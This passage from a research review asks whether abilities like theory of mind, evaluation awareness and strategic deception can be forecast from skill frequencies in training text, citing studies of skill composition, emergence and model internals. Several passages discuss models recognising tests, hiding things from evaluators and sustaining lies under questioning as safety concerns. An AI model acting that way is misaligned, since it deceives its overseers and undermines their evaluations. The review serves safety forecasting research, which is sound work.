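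Arora and Goyal illustrate the consequence with a list of 10,000 skills. If a model trained on 10 billion tokens is competent at single skills, a suitably larger one trained on 10 trillion should be competent at most groups of eight. There are about 10³² ways to draw eight skills in order from such a list, so the corpus can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Almost all the combinations the model is competent at therefore have a frequency of zero in its training text.

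This is the composition view's best theoretical argument, but the guarantee covers most combinations rather than any particular one, so deception could be an exception. The guarantee also applies only to passages like those in the corpus. The frequencies of the components still matter, since the theory implies that groups of common skills tend to emerge sooner than groups of rare ones.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on chatbots. They collected 101 skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and theory of mind, all of which Wikipedia also covers, and asked models to illustrate a random selection of them in a few sentences on an unusual topic. A model might have to write about sewing while using a metaphor, a valid "if P, then Q" argument and an irrelevant point that distracts from the question. Most models of the time struggled with three skills, but GPT-4 did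 reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues used the frequencies of the skills and topics to estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's successes with five skills, and most of its successes with six, involved a combination absent from its training text.

This test supports the premise more directly than the theory does, although the researchers inferred that the combinations were new and could not search GPT-4's corpus for them. It also showed that the frequency of the components matters. When Yu and colleagues dropped the 17 skills most common in web text, the task seemed much harder for most models.

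### Whether deceptive text mixes skills at random

The skills needed to follow a passage about deception appear to occur together much more often than they would by chance. A passage in which someone lies usually also contains someone who is mistaken, and often a motive and a risk of being found out.

Suppose one passage in 1,000 requires a reader to follow a mistaken belief and one in 10,000 requires a reader to follow a lie. If the two were mixed at random, one passage in 10 million would require both, or 1,000 in a corpus of 10 billion passages. But if every lie comes with a mistaken belief, one passage in 10,000 would require both, or a million in the same corpus. The use frequency of a combination that common may well be worth counting. A model could learn such a combination from examples of it, without any special capacity to join skills learned separately.

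Situational awareness may have the opposite problem, because facts about being a language model would rarely occur in the same passage as a dishonest boat seller. Stories about machines that deceive their makers make such combinations more common, but nobody can say without measuring a corpus whether they occur more or less often than chance would predict.

Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by dividing text into clusters, such as everyday writing, finance and science, with random mixing only inside each one. This is more realistic, but they say the theory cannot predict how fast the loss falls within a cluster, so it would give no forecast to a developer who treated deceptive writing as a cluster. Skills may also be harder to combine in some clusters than in others. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), which fine-tuned a model on texts that combined up to three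 skills, cautions that joining two rhetorical skills might be easier than joining a rhetorical skill to a logical one.

A model can also fail to learn to use skills separately if they always occur together in its training data, even if each skill appears many times. In one of Okawa and colleagues' experiments, every property varied across the training pictures, but the properties were misleadingly correlated. The model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles, and further training on a missing combination did not reliably correct this.

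### Tasks that become learnable only after others

The discussion so far has treated the components as independent. If a model cannot learn one skill until it has another, the order in which it learns skills can be completely unrelated to how often they appear in the training text.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this with compositional sparse parity, an extension of the parity task Michaud had used to test the theory of quanta. In each of four basic tasks, a network is given 64 random bits and must determine whether the number of 1s in that task's own four positions is odd or even. In a composite task, it must do the same for all 16 positions together. A network that can do the basic tasks only needs to combine four answers, while one that cannot must find the 16 positions from scratch, which is extremely hard.

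The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of all five tasks. The networks learned the basic tasks first, and 27 of the 40 then learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, which raised its share of the training data from a fifth to 100%. None of these networks had learned it after two billion examples.

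Frequency alone could not have predicted either result. In the first experiment, all five tasks were equally common, but networks learned the composite task last. In the second, a higher frequency came with no learning at all. Networks with one hidden layer also learned the composite task less often, in 19 of 40 runs, and much more slowly. This fits the explanation that a network works out the four basic answers in one layer and combines them in the next. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and do not know whether real tasks depend on each other as strongly. Parities are an extreme case because knowing 15 of the 16 positions does not help, whereas someone who half understands another person's beliefs can still predict some of what that person will do.

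Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found the same kind of dependence with three equally common tasks. Two of the tasks were each to compute the parity of two bits, and the third was to compute the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task just as it finished learning the other two. When the researchers replaced the third task with one on four unrelated bits, the network learned the replacement much later, so learning the first two tasks had helped.

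They also built the Resource model, a set of equations in which skills compete for a network's capacity to change and a skill can have others as prerequisites. In one simulation, the second skill required the first and the third required the second. The first skill was the rarest and the third was the most common. The model learned the skills in order from rarest to most common.

A skill can also become learnable once the model has either of two other skills. Evaluation awareness might be like this, since a model could recognise a test from its format or from an implausible story. The slowest component would then no longer determine when the ability appears, because the model could do without it.

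### Skills learned one after another

A skill that is ten times rarer than another need not take ten times as long to learn, even when neither is a prerequisite for the other. Liu and colleagues trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and progress on it became rapid just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

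They trace it to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task ten times rarer produces a tenth of the change. SignGD, an extreme version of the popular optimizer Adam, changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. While the common task's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned that task, its gradient almost disappears. The rarer task's gradient then determines the directions, and the changes are just as large. In simulations, Adam's behaviour fell between those of gradient descent and SignGD.

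The Domino model simplifies this further by assuming that the network learns skills strictly in order of frequency and that each takes the same time, t₀, so the n-th skill is complete after about n × t₀. Learning time therefore depends directly on a skill's rank and only indirectly on its frequency. With α at 0.34, a skill ten times rarer is 5.6 times further down the order, so it takes 5.6 times as long instead of ten. For multitask sparse parity, with α at 0.4, the Domino model would give a factor of 5.2, which is closer to the measured 6.5 than the theory of quanta's prediction.

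The Domino model also predicts that loss should fall with training steps or data at the same rate as it falls with parameters. Liu and colleagues point out that this prediction is closer to the corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 than that of the theory of quanta. Anyone who believes that models learn skills in order of frequency can therefore explain the exponents by changing the assumption about learning time. But they would have to give up the simple forecast that a skill needs τ/p tokens, which rests on the original assumption.

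The model is unlikely to hold exactly for language. It requires each skill to be far rarer than the one before, but in a power law the 1,000th and 1,001st skills are almost equally common. In the researchers' simulations, the strict sequence appeared only when frequencies fell steeply, and then only for the first few skills.

### Frequency against difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, bring frequency and dependence into one formula. The time a network needs to learn a skill is approximately proportional to

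κ / p

where p is how often examples require the skill and κ is its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. Their example is a network that has to compute x⁸. This is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times.

In this notation, the composition view is a claim about κ. If learning the components makes a composite 1,000 times easier, the model will from then on learn it as fast as a skill that is 1,000 times more common and as hard as the composite originally was. The frequency view is right when κ is about the same for every skill. Minniti and colleagues tested that case with 64 independent parity tasks of equal difficulty. The more common tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

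They then gave the network pairs of tasks, a parent and a child built from it, and changed only how often each appeared. When the child was 1.1 times as common as the parent, the network learned the parent first. When the child was five times as common, the network usually learned the child first, apparently without using the parent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* reports that language models also learned several composite tasks before one or both of their parts.

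A composite ability's own frequency can therefore matter if it is high enough. Some lies are stock phrases, such as telling a creditor that the cheque is in the post, and a model could learn to produce them without representing anyone's beliefs. If it did, lies in its output would be poor evidence that it had the component abilities of strategic misrepresentation.

Michaud also describes mechanisms that are often needed but hard to learn, and he hopes that the mechanisms relevant to safety are of this kind. Suppose that one mechanism is useful on one token in 10,000 and another on one in 100 million, and that the first is 10,000 times harder to learn. The formula implies that a model would learn both at about the same time. But a researcher who examined a million tokens would expect to find 100 uses of the first and probably none of the second. If each use reduced the loss equally, the first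 would also lower the average loss 10,000 times as much, so it would be much easier to notice when the model learned it.

Theory of mind could plausibly be such a mechanism, since fiction and conversation constantly depend on what people believe. The same case is harder to make for recognising an evaluation. A common mechanism would be easier to find in a trained model, but the difficulty of learning it would make it harder to forecast when it will appear, because researchers can estimate from a corpus how often a model would use a mechanism but not how hard it will be to learn.

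### Skills that work alone but not together

The remaining premise is that a model needs little training to combine skills it already has. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), by researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and elsewhere, tests this directly. The researchers used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and left those parameters unchanged. For each new skill, they trained a soft prompt, a block of 20 input vectors that the model processes before the task as if they were extra tokens. Six of the skills transformed strings of digits. One moved the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782, and another swapped neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

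To have a model apply two skills in order, the researchers placed both blocks before the input. They compared the pair's accuracy with the product of the two skills' separate accuracies, which is the expected accuracy if neither skill interferes with the other. If each skill works 95% of the time, the pair should work about 90% of the time. On all four models, all 27 ordered pairs scored significantly below the product in at least two of three training runs. On the inputs that best distinguished the possible errors, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4%. When the model applied the first skill, wrote out the result and applied the second in a separate call, accuracy rose to between 88% and 100%.

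Pairs of six record-editing skills did no better. The researchers compared these pairs with performance over two calls instead of the product, and all 70 eligible pairs across three models fell well short.

Okawa and colleagues' formula would greatly overestimate how well the model combines these skills, since having both barely helped it use them together. But the researchers had trained each block separately and added it to a finished model, whereas pretraining develops all of a model's skills at once in the same parameters. One comparison suggests that this difference matters, since the model combined the same digit skills with operations that it already knew and that had appeared beside them in training, with a median accuracy of 100%.

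However, a skill trained to work with one block did not always work with another that performed the same operation. On two of the models, the researchers retrained each skill alongside fixed blocks for other skills, and median accuracy on the pairs reached 98% and 95%. When they replaced those blocks with separately trained ones that performed the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%.

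If skills from pretraining behave at all like this, a model will most easily combine skills that already appear together in its corpus. The frequency of the combination would then matter again, and a model would find it easier to track someone's mistaken belief while lying than to hide something from an evaluator. The success with two calls suggests that a model might also combine skills by writing out intermediate steps. It might work out what an evaluator believes, read its own conclusion and then choose what to say, even if it could not do all of this in a single pass. Reinforcement learning that encourages such reasoning could then make a composite ability appear earlier.

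## The view that there are no discrete units to rank

The frequency and composition views both assume that at any moment a model either has a skill or lacks it. On the third view, a network improves gradually at everything, and "having" a skill only means scoring above a threshold that a researcher chose. Nothing inside the network has to change at that threshold, so the order in which abilities appear would partly depend on how researchers test them.

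### How steady improvement can look like a jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and larger ones have, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p. If its errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

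accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.85 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers grows more than fivefold, while the number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right will answer about one question in 1,000 correctly, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

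The same arithmetic applies to the composition view, with component abilities in place of tokens. A sudden rise in a test score therefore can't show whether a model has just acquired the last component it needed or has only become slightly more reliable at every step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only a fully correct answer counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared under the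 Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

They also created a jump on purpose. When they trained networks to reconstruct small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

A smoother score isn't always better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724. Only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. The survey also questions the statistic used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, because four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the threshold for emergence.

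For deception, all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes realistic. Someone trying to keep up a false account through ten questions fails if one answer contradicts the rest. A model that handles each question correctly 80% of the time would get through about one such interview in nine, and at 95% it would get through about six in ten. An improvement like this could make the model much more dangerous without it learning a new ability.

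### Jumps that a smoother score does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps never happen, and later work has found some. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two collections of exam questions at intermediate points in training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not all, and leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

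The loss on a single token is a useful check because it involves no pass mark and doesn't require several tokens to all be right. Across the Pythia models, this loss fell sharply on some tokens but gradually on most. Michaud and colleagues attribute the gradual declines to "polygenic" tokens, a term they take from genetics for tokens that depend on many quanta. They recognised that this explanation makes the theory hard to refute.

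The sharp drops are not clear evidence for quanta either. Two models of the same size can differ on a particular token because they had different random seeds, which fix a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. When a curve includes only one model of each size, a sharp drop could come from the seeds rather than from size.

### What changes when only the random seed changes

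Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did badly. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The share of networks that succeeded rose mostly gradually with size, but someone who trained only one network at each size could still see a sudden jump, at a size that depended on the seed.

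They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer at random 80 times and continued the training. They mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and varied the share of questions:

| Share of MMLU questions in the training mix | Result across 80 seeds |
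|---|---|
| 5% | Most models scored near zero |
| 10% | One group scored near zero, the other 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All models scored around 25% or more |

Guessing gives 25%, so the successful models had mainly learned to answer in the required format. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B did this consistently when the share was 10%.

Strict gradualism doesn't explain these results well, because few models had half-learned the format. But the results also limit how precise a forecast based on frequency can be. Seeing the format more often raised the chance that a model would learn it, but didn't determine whether a particular model would. A developer who trains a large model only once gets one draw from such a distribution. A forecast that gives a single onset for theory of mind, without a probability, would be too precise even if somebody had measured perfectly how often the training text uses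 it.

### Progress before the score moves

A test can also miss progress that has already happened. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on ten tasks with known solutions, such as adding binary numbers and finding a path through a network. On six of them, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training computation and then fell rapidly.

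The researchers looked inside the models for intermediate results that a standard solution would use. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column overflows. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. The probe could detect the carry for early positions in the answer while the model's loss was still flat. When the researchers removed the carry signal from a model that had mastered 16-bit addition, its loss rose from almost zero to 0.03, whereas removing a random direction made almost no difference. Another early feature, the next digit of the first number, did not matter for sums of that length, so a probe can also detect information that the model doesn't need.

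Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because these tasks are all-or-nothing, and a model that computes only some of the carries still gets answers wrong. In that case, the model learns the parts before its test results improve. If evaluation awareness developed this way, a model could represent the difference between a test and real use well before any behavioural test detected it. There would then be at least two defensible answers to the question of when the model acquired the skill.

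### Why there is no single list of features

If researchers could list a network's internal units, they could rank those units without relying on tests. The best-known tool for listing them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of punctuation.

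However, the features depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher has to choose. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a single feature for punctuation can split into separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A general feature may also remain but stop responding in cases that a more specific one covers. Its measured frequency would then understate how often the model uses the general concept.

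In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough dictionary would give a unique, complete list of indivisible features. They compared eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the small language model GPT-2. The larger dictionaries contained information that the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But the larger ones also contained compound features. When the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder on the features, one for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

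Compounds appear because the method rewards using few features at once. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, so it can describe a blue square with one feature instead of two. The compounds may therefore come from the method and not from the model, and Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a true list of features exists. Until someone finds one, the rank of "mistaken belief" depends on whether the dictionary has one feature for it or 50 narrower ones, such as mistaken husbands and mistaken detectives.

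### Sudden changes beneath a smooth average

Since 2025 several groups have looked for discrete changes that a smooth average might hide. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) recorded the loss on a million tokens throughout a training run. The researchers divided the run into ten periods and picked five tokens with a strong signal from each. In every period, the loss on these tokens fell from one level to a lower one within a limited stretch of training, and an S-shaped curve fitted the change well. This selection favours the discrete view, because tokens with a clear drop also have a strong signal. Still, the drops came at widely different times, as the theory of quanta requires.

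In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tested the idea behind polygenic tokens. Each training step moves a network's parameters in many directions at once. Their method estimates how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each token, which splits a single smooth loss curve into several that can drop at different times. They then group the tokens whose curves for a given direction have similar shapes.

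They first tried this on a small model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that involve a carry. In the best group for carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, about what chance would give. When they split the loss by direction, that figure rose to 97%, and over a third of the groups changed suddenly after the ordinary loss had levelled off.

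In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the groups mostly matched grammatical patterns. One contained the words "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France". Some changes that made the model better at these phrases made it worse at similar-looking items in lists.

This is better evidence than calling every smooth token polygenic, because the method finds separate drops in the data. But Kangaslahti and colleagues had to choose which directions to examine. They used those in which the loss curved most steeply, and they call the ideal choice an open question. Different directions might produce different breakthroughs, much as changing the dictionary size changes the features.

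Minniti and colleagues showed in a controlled setting that the polygenic explanation can work. Across their 64 parity tasks, the drop in average loss lasted 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single task. They also built tasks with two parts. The loss on one of these tasks fell to an intermediate level when the network learned the first part, then fell again when it learned the second. If a task had many parts, the separate drops would be hard to distinguish from a gradual decline.

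They then tried to recover the units from a network that had learned to write numbers as English words, turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". Their procedure found 13 candidate units, and a model built from these matched 84.7% of the original's predictions. The number of units depends partly on how fine the analysis is, since a finer one of the same network used 22. Number names also follow a compact set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues leave open whether their account holds for harder skills, which a network might learn gradually or assemble from partly learned routines. Theory of mind could easily be such a skill.

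### The weak quanta hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues presented their theory as informal conjectures that networks decompose into smaller parts, that models of different sizes perform the same computations, that what they learn is discrete, and that the distribution of the data produces the scaling laws. Someone can accept some of these and reject others. Under a weak quanta hypothesis, a network still consists of many mechanisms, each useful on a small part of the text, but it can learn each of them gradually.

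Frequency would still matter on this hypothesis. Suppose that a model's error rate on a skill falls with the square root of the number of times it has met the skill, and reaches 10% after 100,000 uses. If the skill helps on one token in 100 million, the forecast depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Uses needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25,000 | 2.5 trillion |
| 90% | 100,000 | 10 trillion |
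| 95% | 400,000 | 40 trillion |

If one skill were ten times rarer than another but otherwise alike, it would still need ten times as much text to reach any given pass mark, so developers could rank the two by frequency. But they could no longer name a single point at which a skill appears, because raising the pass mark from 80% to 95% makes the forecast amount of text 16 times larger.

If two skills improve at different rates, the order in which a model acquires them can depend on the pass mark. A model might reach 70% on false belief tasks before it reaches 70% at recognising when it is being tested, but reach 95% at recognising tests first. A ranking of theory of mind, situational awareness and strategic misrepresentation would then be true only for particular tests and pass marks.

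Developers can sometimes derive a pass mark from the use that worries them. For example, to have an even chance of sustaining a lie through ten questions, a model must handle each question correctly about 93% of the time. A forecast of when a model could sustain such a lie should use that figure, even if the model passed an easier test of deception much earlier.

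## Theory of mind: one mechanism or several

Psychologists had a test for theory of mind decades before language models existed. Researchers have since given it to dozens of models, repeated it at many points in training, and examined the internals of a few models as they solved it. If theory of mind is a single skill with its own frequency in training text, a model should have a mechanism used for reasoning about beliefs and little else, and that mechanism should start working at a definite point in training.

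### The false belief task

In the original version, Wimmer and Perner told children a story like the one about Anna's keys, in which a boy called Maxi goes out and his mother moves his chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one. The children had to point to where Maxi would look. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) report in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

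A child who reports where the chocolate really is will fail. The test also needs a true belief version, in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, because otherwise a child who always named the first cupboard would pass.

Psychologists disagree about what passing the false-belief task shows. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) summarises the criticisms. Paul Bloom and Tim German objected in 2000 that the task also requires abilities unrelated to understanding minds. Later studies found that scores correlate only weakly with other tests of theory of mind and predict social behaviour poorly. In 2023 Joe Gough questioned whether people have a single coherent ability that can be called "theory of mind". However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that people score similarly when they retake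 the test, and that their scores correlate with skills such as detecting lies. Researchers also disagree about the age of onset. Some report that infants under two pass when the test doesn't rely on complex language, while others accept only tests that use language.

A test of theory of mind should also be impossible to pass with simpler abilities alone. In 1990 Deborah Zaitchik compared false beliefs with "false" photographs. Someone photographs an object, the object then moves, and the child has to say where it is in the picture. A photograph has no mind, but it goes out of date just as Maxi's belief does. In adults, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs. Many researchers take this as evidence that people have mechanisms specifically for thinking about minds, although some dispute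 it.

### Swapping the outputs of attention heads

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked for such machinery in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They examined its attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. The model has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers.

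In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. Its owner, Bob, then moves it to Juniper Lane, either after she has driven on or while she is watching. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. It must work out whether her belief about the truck's location is still true, and then which street to name.

The researchers separated these two steps with pairs of stories that differed in only one step. For example, the truck might move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing in one story, and from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches in the other. The right answer is Elm Avenue in both stories, but her belief is out of date only in the first.

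They ran the model on the first story and recorded the output of a single head at the last token, just before the answer. Then they ran the second story, replacing that head's output with the recorded one. If the head carried only the name of the street, the replacement should have no effect, because the name is the same in both stories. If it carried the information that Alice's belief was out of date, the model should become more likely to answer with the wrong street. They did this for every head, then repeated the test with pairs of stories in which the belief was equally up to date but the right streets differed.

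The two kinds of pair identified largely different heads, with only five in common. The heads that detected divergence were concentrated in layers 29 to 35, and those that retrieved the answer in layers 36 to 46. When two stories differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects. Across all heads, the correlation between this sum and the measured effect was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effect alone and 0.72 for the answer effect alone. The correlation for the sum was almost the same in Google's Gemma-2-27B.

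The earlier heads seem to control where the later ones attend. When the model processed a false belief story, the later heads attended mainly to the truck's old location. After the researchers subtracted the divergence signal just before the layers containing those heads, the heads attended more to the truck's current location. Adding the signal to a true belief story had the opposite effect.

### The same heads in photographs and code

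Sahin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with photographs of the truck and with short Python programs. In Python, writing `b = a.copy()` gives b its own copy of a list, which keeps the old values when a changes. Writing `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so b changes too. The copy resembles Alice's beliefs after she has driven away, and the second name resembles her beliefs while she is still watching.

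Largely the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. The heads' effects on the belief task correlated at 0.87 with their effects on the code task and at 0.76 with their effects on the photograph task. To test whether the heads also carried the same signal across tasks, the researchers took 22 that mattered for beliefs and measured how their outputs changed when a photograph or a list went out of date. They then added that change to the heads' outputs while the model worked on another task. The table shows how far this moved the model towards the alternative answer, relative to the effect of a signal taken from the same task.

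| Task the model was doing | Signal from belief stories | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stories | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from Python lists was three quarters as effective at changing the model's answer about Alice as a signal from stories about beliefs. Transfer from the stories to the lists was weaker, so the tasks share much of their mechanism but not all of it.

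This is the best evidence so far that solving a false belief story is a composite ability. The parts are identifiable, they are also used for other tasks, and their effects are nearly additive. The evidence also gives the frequency view some support, because a divergence detector used for many kinds of text is much like what a quantum is supposed to be, although that quantum would not be theory of mind.

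The experiment does not rule out machinery specific to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues say that other heads could still be specialised, even though they found shared ones. They used only three story templates, each with a single change and two possible answers, so the models could also have relied on an abstract template for such stories. They also did not test beliefs about beliefs, or stories in which the model has to keep track of two characters' different outdated beliefs.

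If code and photographs also train the divergence detector, a forecast based only on counting false belief stories could be far too high. Suppose that predicting text requires the detector on one token in 10 million because of such stories, and on one in a million because of code, old timetables and other outdated records. If a model needs 100,000 uses to learn the detector, the illustrative figure from earlier, a developer who counted only the stories would forecast that this takes a trillion tokens. Counting all the sources gives 11 uses per 10 million tokens, so the model would need only about 91 billion. Removing every story about a mistaken person from the corpus would raise that to 100 billion, a delay of just a tenth.

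However, Sahin and colleagues studied finished models, so they could not tell which texts had formed the heads, or whether the heads formed in pretraining or post-training. A model might learn from stories to detect divergence and then reuse the mechanism for code. Developers could find out more by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes code, and comparing when each begins to pass the false belief task.

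### Claims of specialised machinery

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, appear to have found the opposite. They estimated how strongly each parameter affected a model's loss on theory-of-mind stories, set aside the parameters that mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the most sensitive of the rest with an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters (about 80,000 in a model with 8 billion) substantially lowered its scores on these stories, while random changes had no effect. A journal published the study in August 2025 as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work.

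But the same changes made the models worse at repeating a sequence of tokens, and made most of them worse at the MMLU exam. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position in a text. They found no comparable set of parameters in models without it, and one of these, Jamba-1.5-Mini, did better on the stories after the change. The parameters therefore seem to help a model track word positions, which it needs to follow who was present in a story, rather than being dedicated to theory of mind.

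Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *On Emergent Social World Models*. In 20 models, they looked for the internal units that responded most differently to stories about mental states than to control stories. The controls included a printed bus timetable that had gone out of date, so units that only detect a mismatch between a record and reality should have been less likely to stand out. Switching off the selected units, at most 1% of the total, made the models worse at theory-of-mind tasks and at pragmatics (working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words). Switching off the same number of units that had responded least had smaller effects on both.

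These units may help the model handle mental states in a way that a plain divergence detector would not. But they were not specific to beliefs, and switching them off had a similar effect on entity tracking, which means following which objects are where. The result also depended on how the researchers chose the units. With only three of the eight methods they tried, switching off the chosen units affected theory of mind and pragmatics clearly more than switching off the least responsive units.

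Tsvilodub and colleagues also labelled their tests using a scheme that divides theory of mind into seven abilities: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perception and non-literal communication. The abilities a test required helped predict how well models did on it. Differences in difficulty could explain this, but the result does not support the idea that a model acquires all seven at once.

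### When models begin to pass

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues gave the false belief task to 41 open models from five families. In each of the 192 passages, one person put an object in one place and another person moved it, with or without the first person's knowledge. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places at the end of the last sentence. In 14 models, these probabilities depended reliably on whether the first person knew about the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average model scored 56.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

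Models with ten times as many parameters scored about eight percentage points higher on average. The number of training tokens made no significant difference, which seems to count against the frequency view, since more text should teach a model rarer skills. But the analysis estimated the effects of model size and amount of text separately, so it would have missed a benefit that required both.

Rivière and colleagues found such a benefit. They tested two model families at many points in training: Pythia and OLMo 2, which was trained on roughly ten times as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its larger training set. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in pretraining.

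Kouwenhoven and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 and found that it did better than chance on false beliefs after 12.5% of its training text. This need not contradict the late onset in the other study, whose checkpoints were spaced logarithmically. On that scale, an eighth of the way through is already late. OLMo 2's corpus is also ten times the size of Pythia's, so an eighth of it is only slightly more text than the Pythia models were trained on in total. A threshold near 400 billion tokens would therefore fit both families. Assuming the illustrative 100,000 uses, this threshold corresponds to about one use per 4 million tokens. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because the two corpora contain different text.

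All this fits the frequency view, in which a model's size and data jointly limit what it learns. It fits the composition view equally well, because a model may need both size and data to learn the slowest component.

The order in which OLMo 2 learned related skills fits more than one explanation. It scored over 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text. Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter model about plain facts in the stories, such as where an object was at the beginning and at the end. It generally learned to answer these questions earlier than questions about where a character would look, and it answered them more accurately. This order would make sense if following a scene is a component of following a belief. The frequency view predicts the same order, because grammar and the locations of objects presumably matter on far more tokens than false beliefs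 do.

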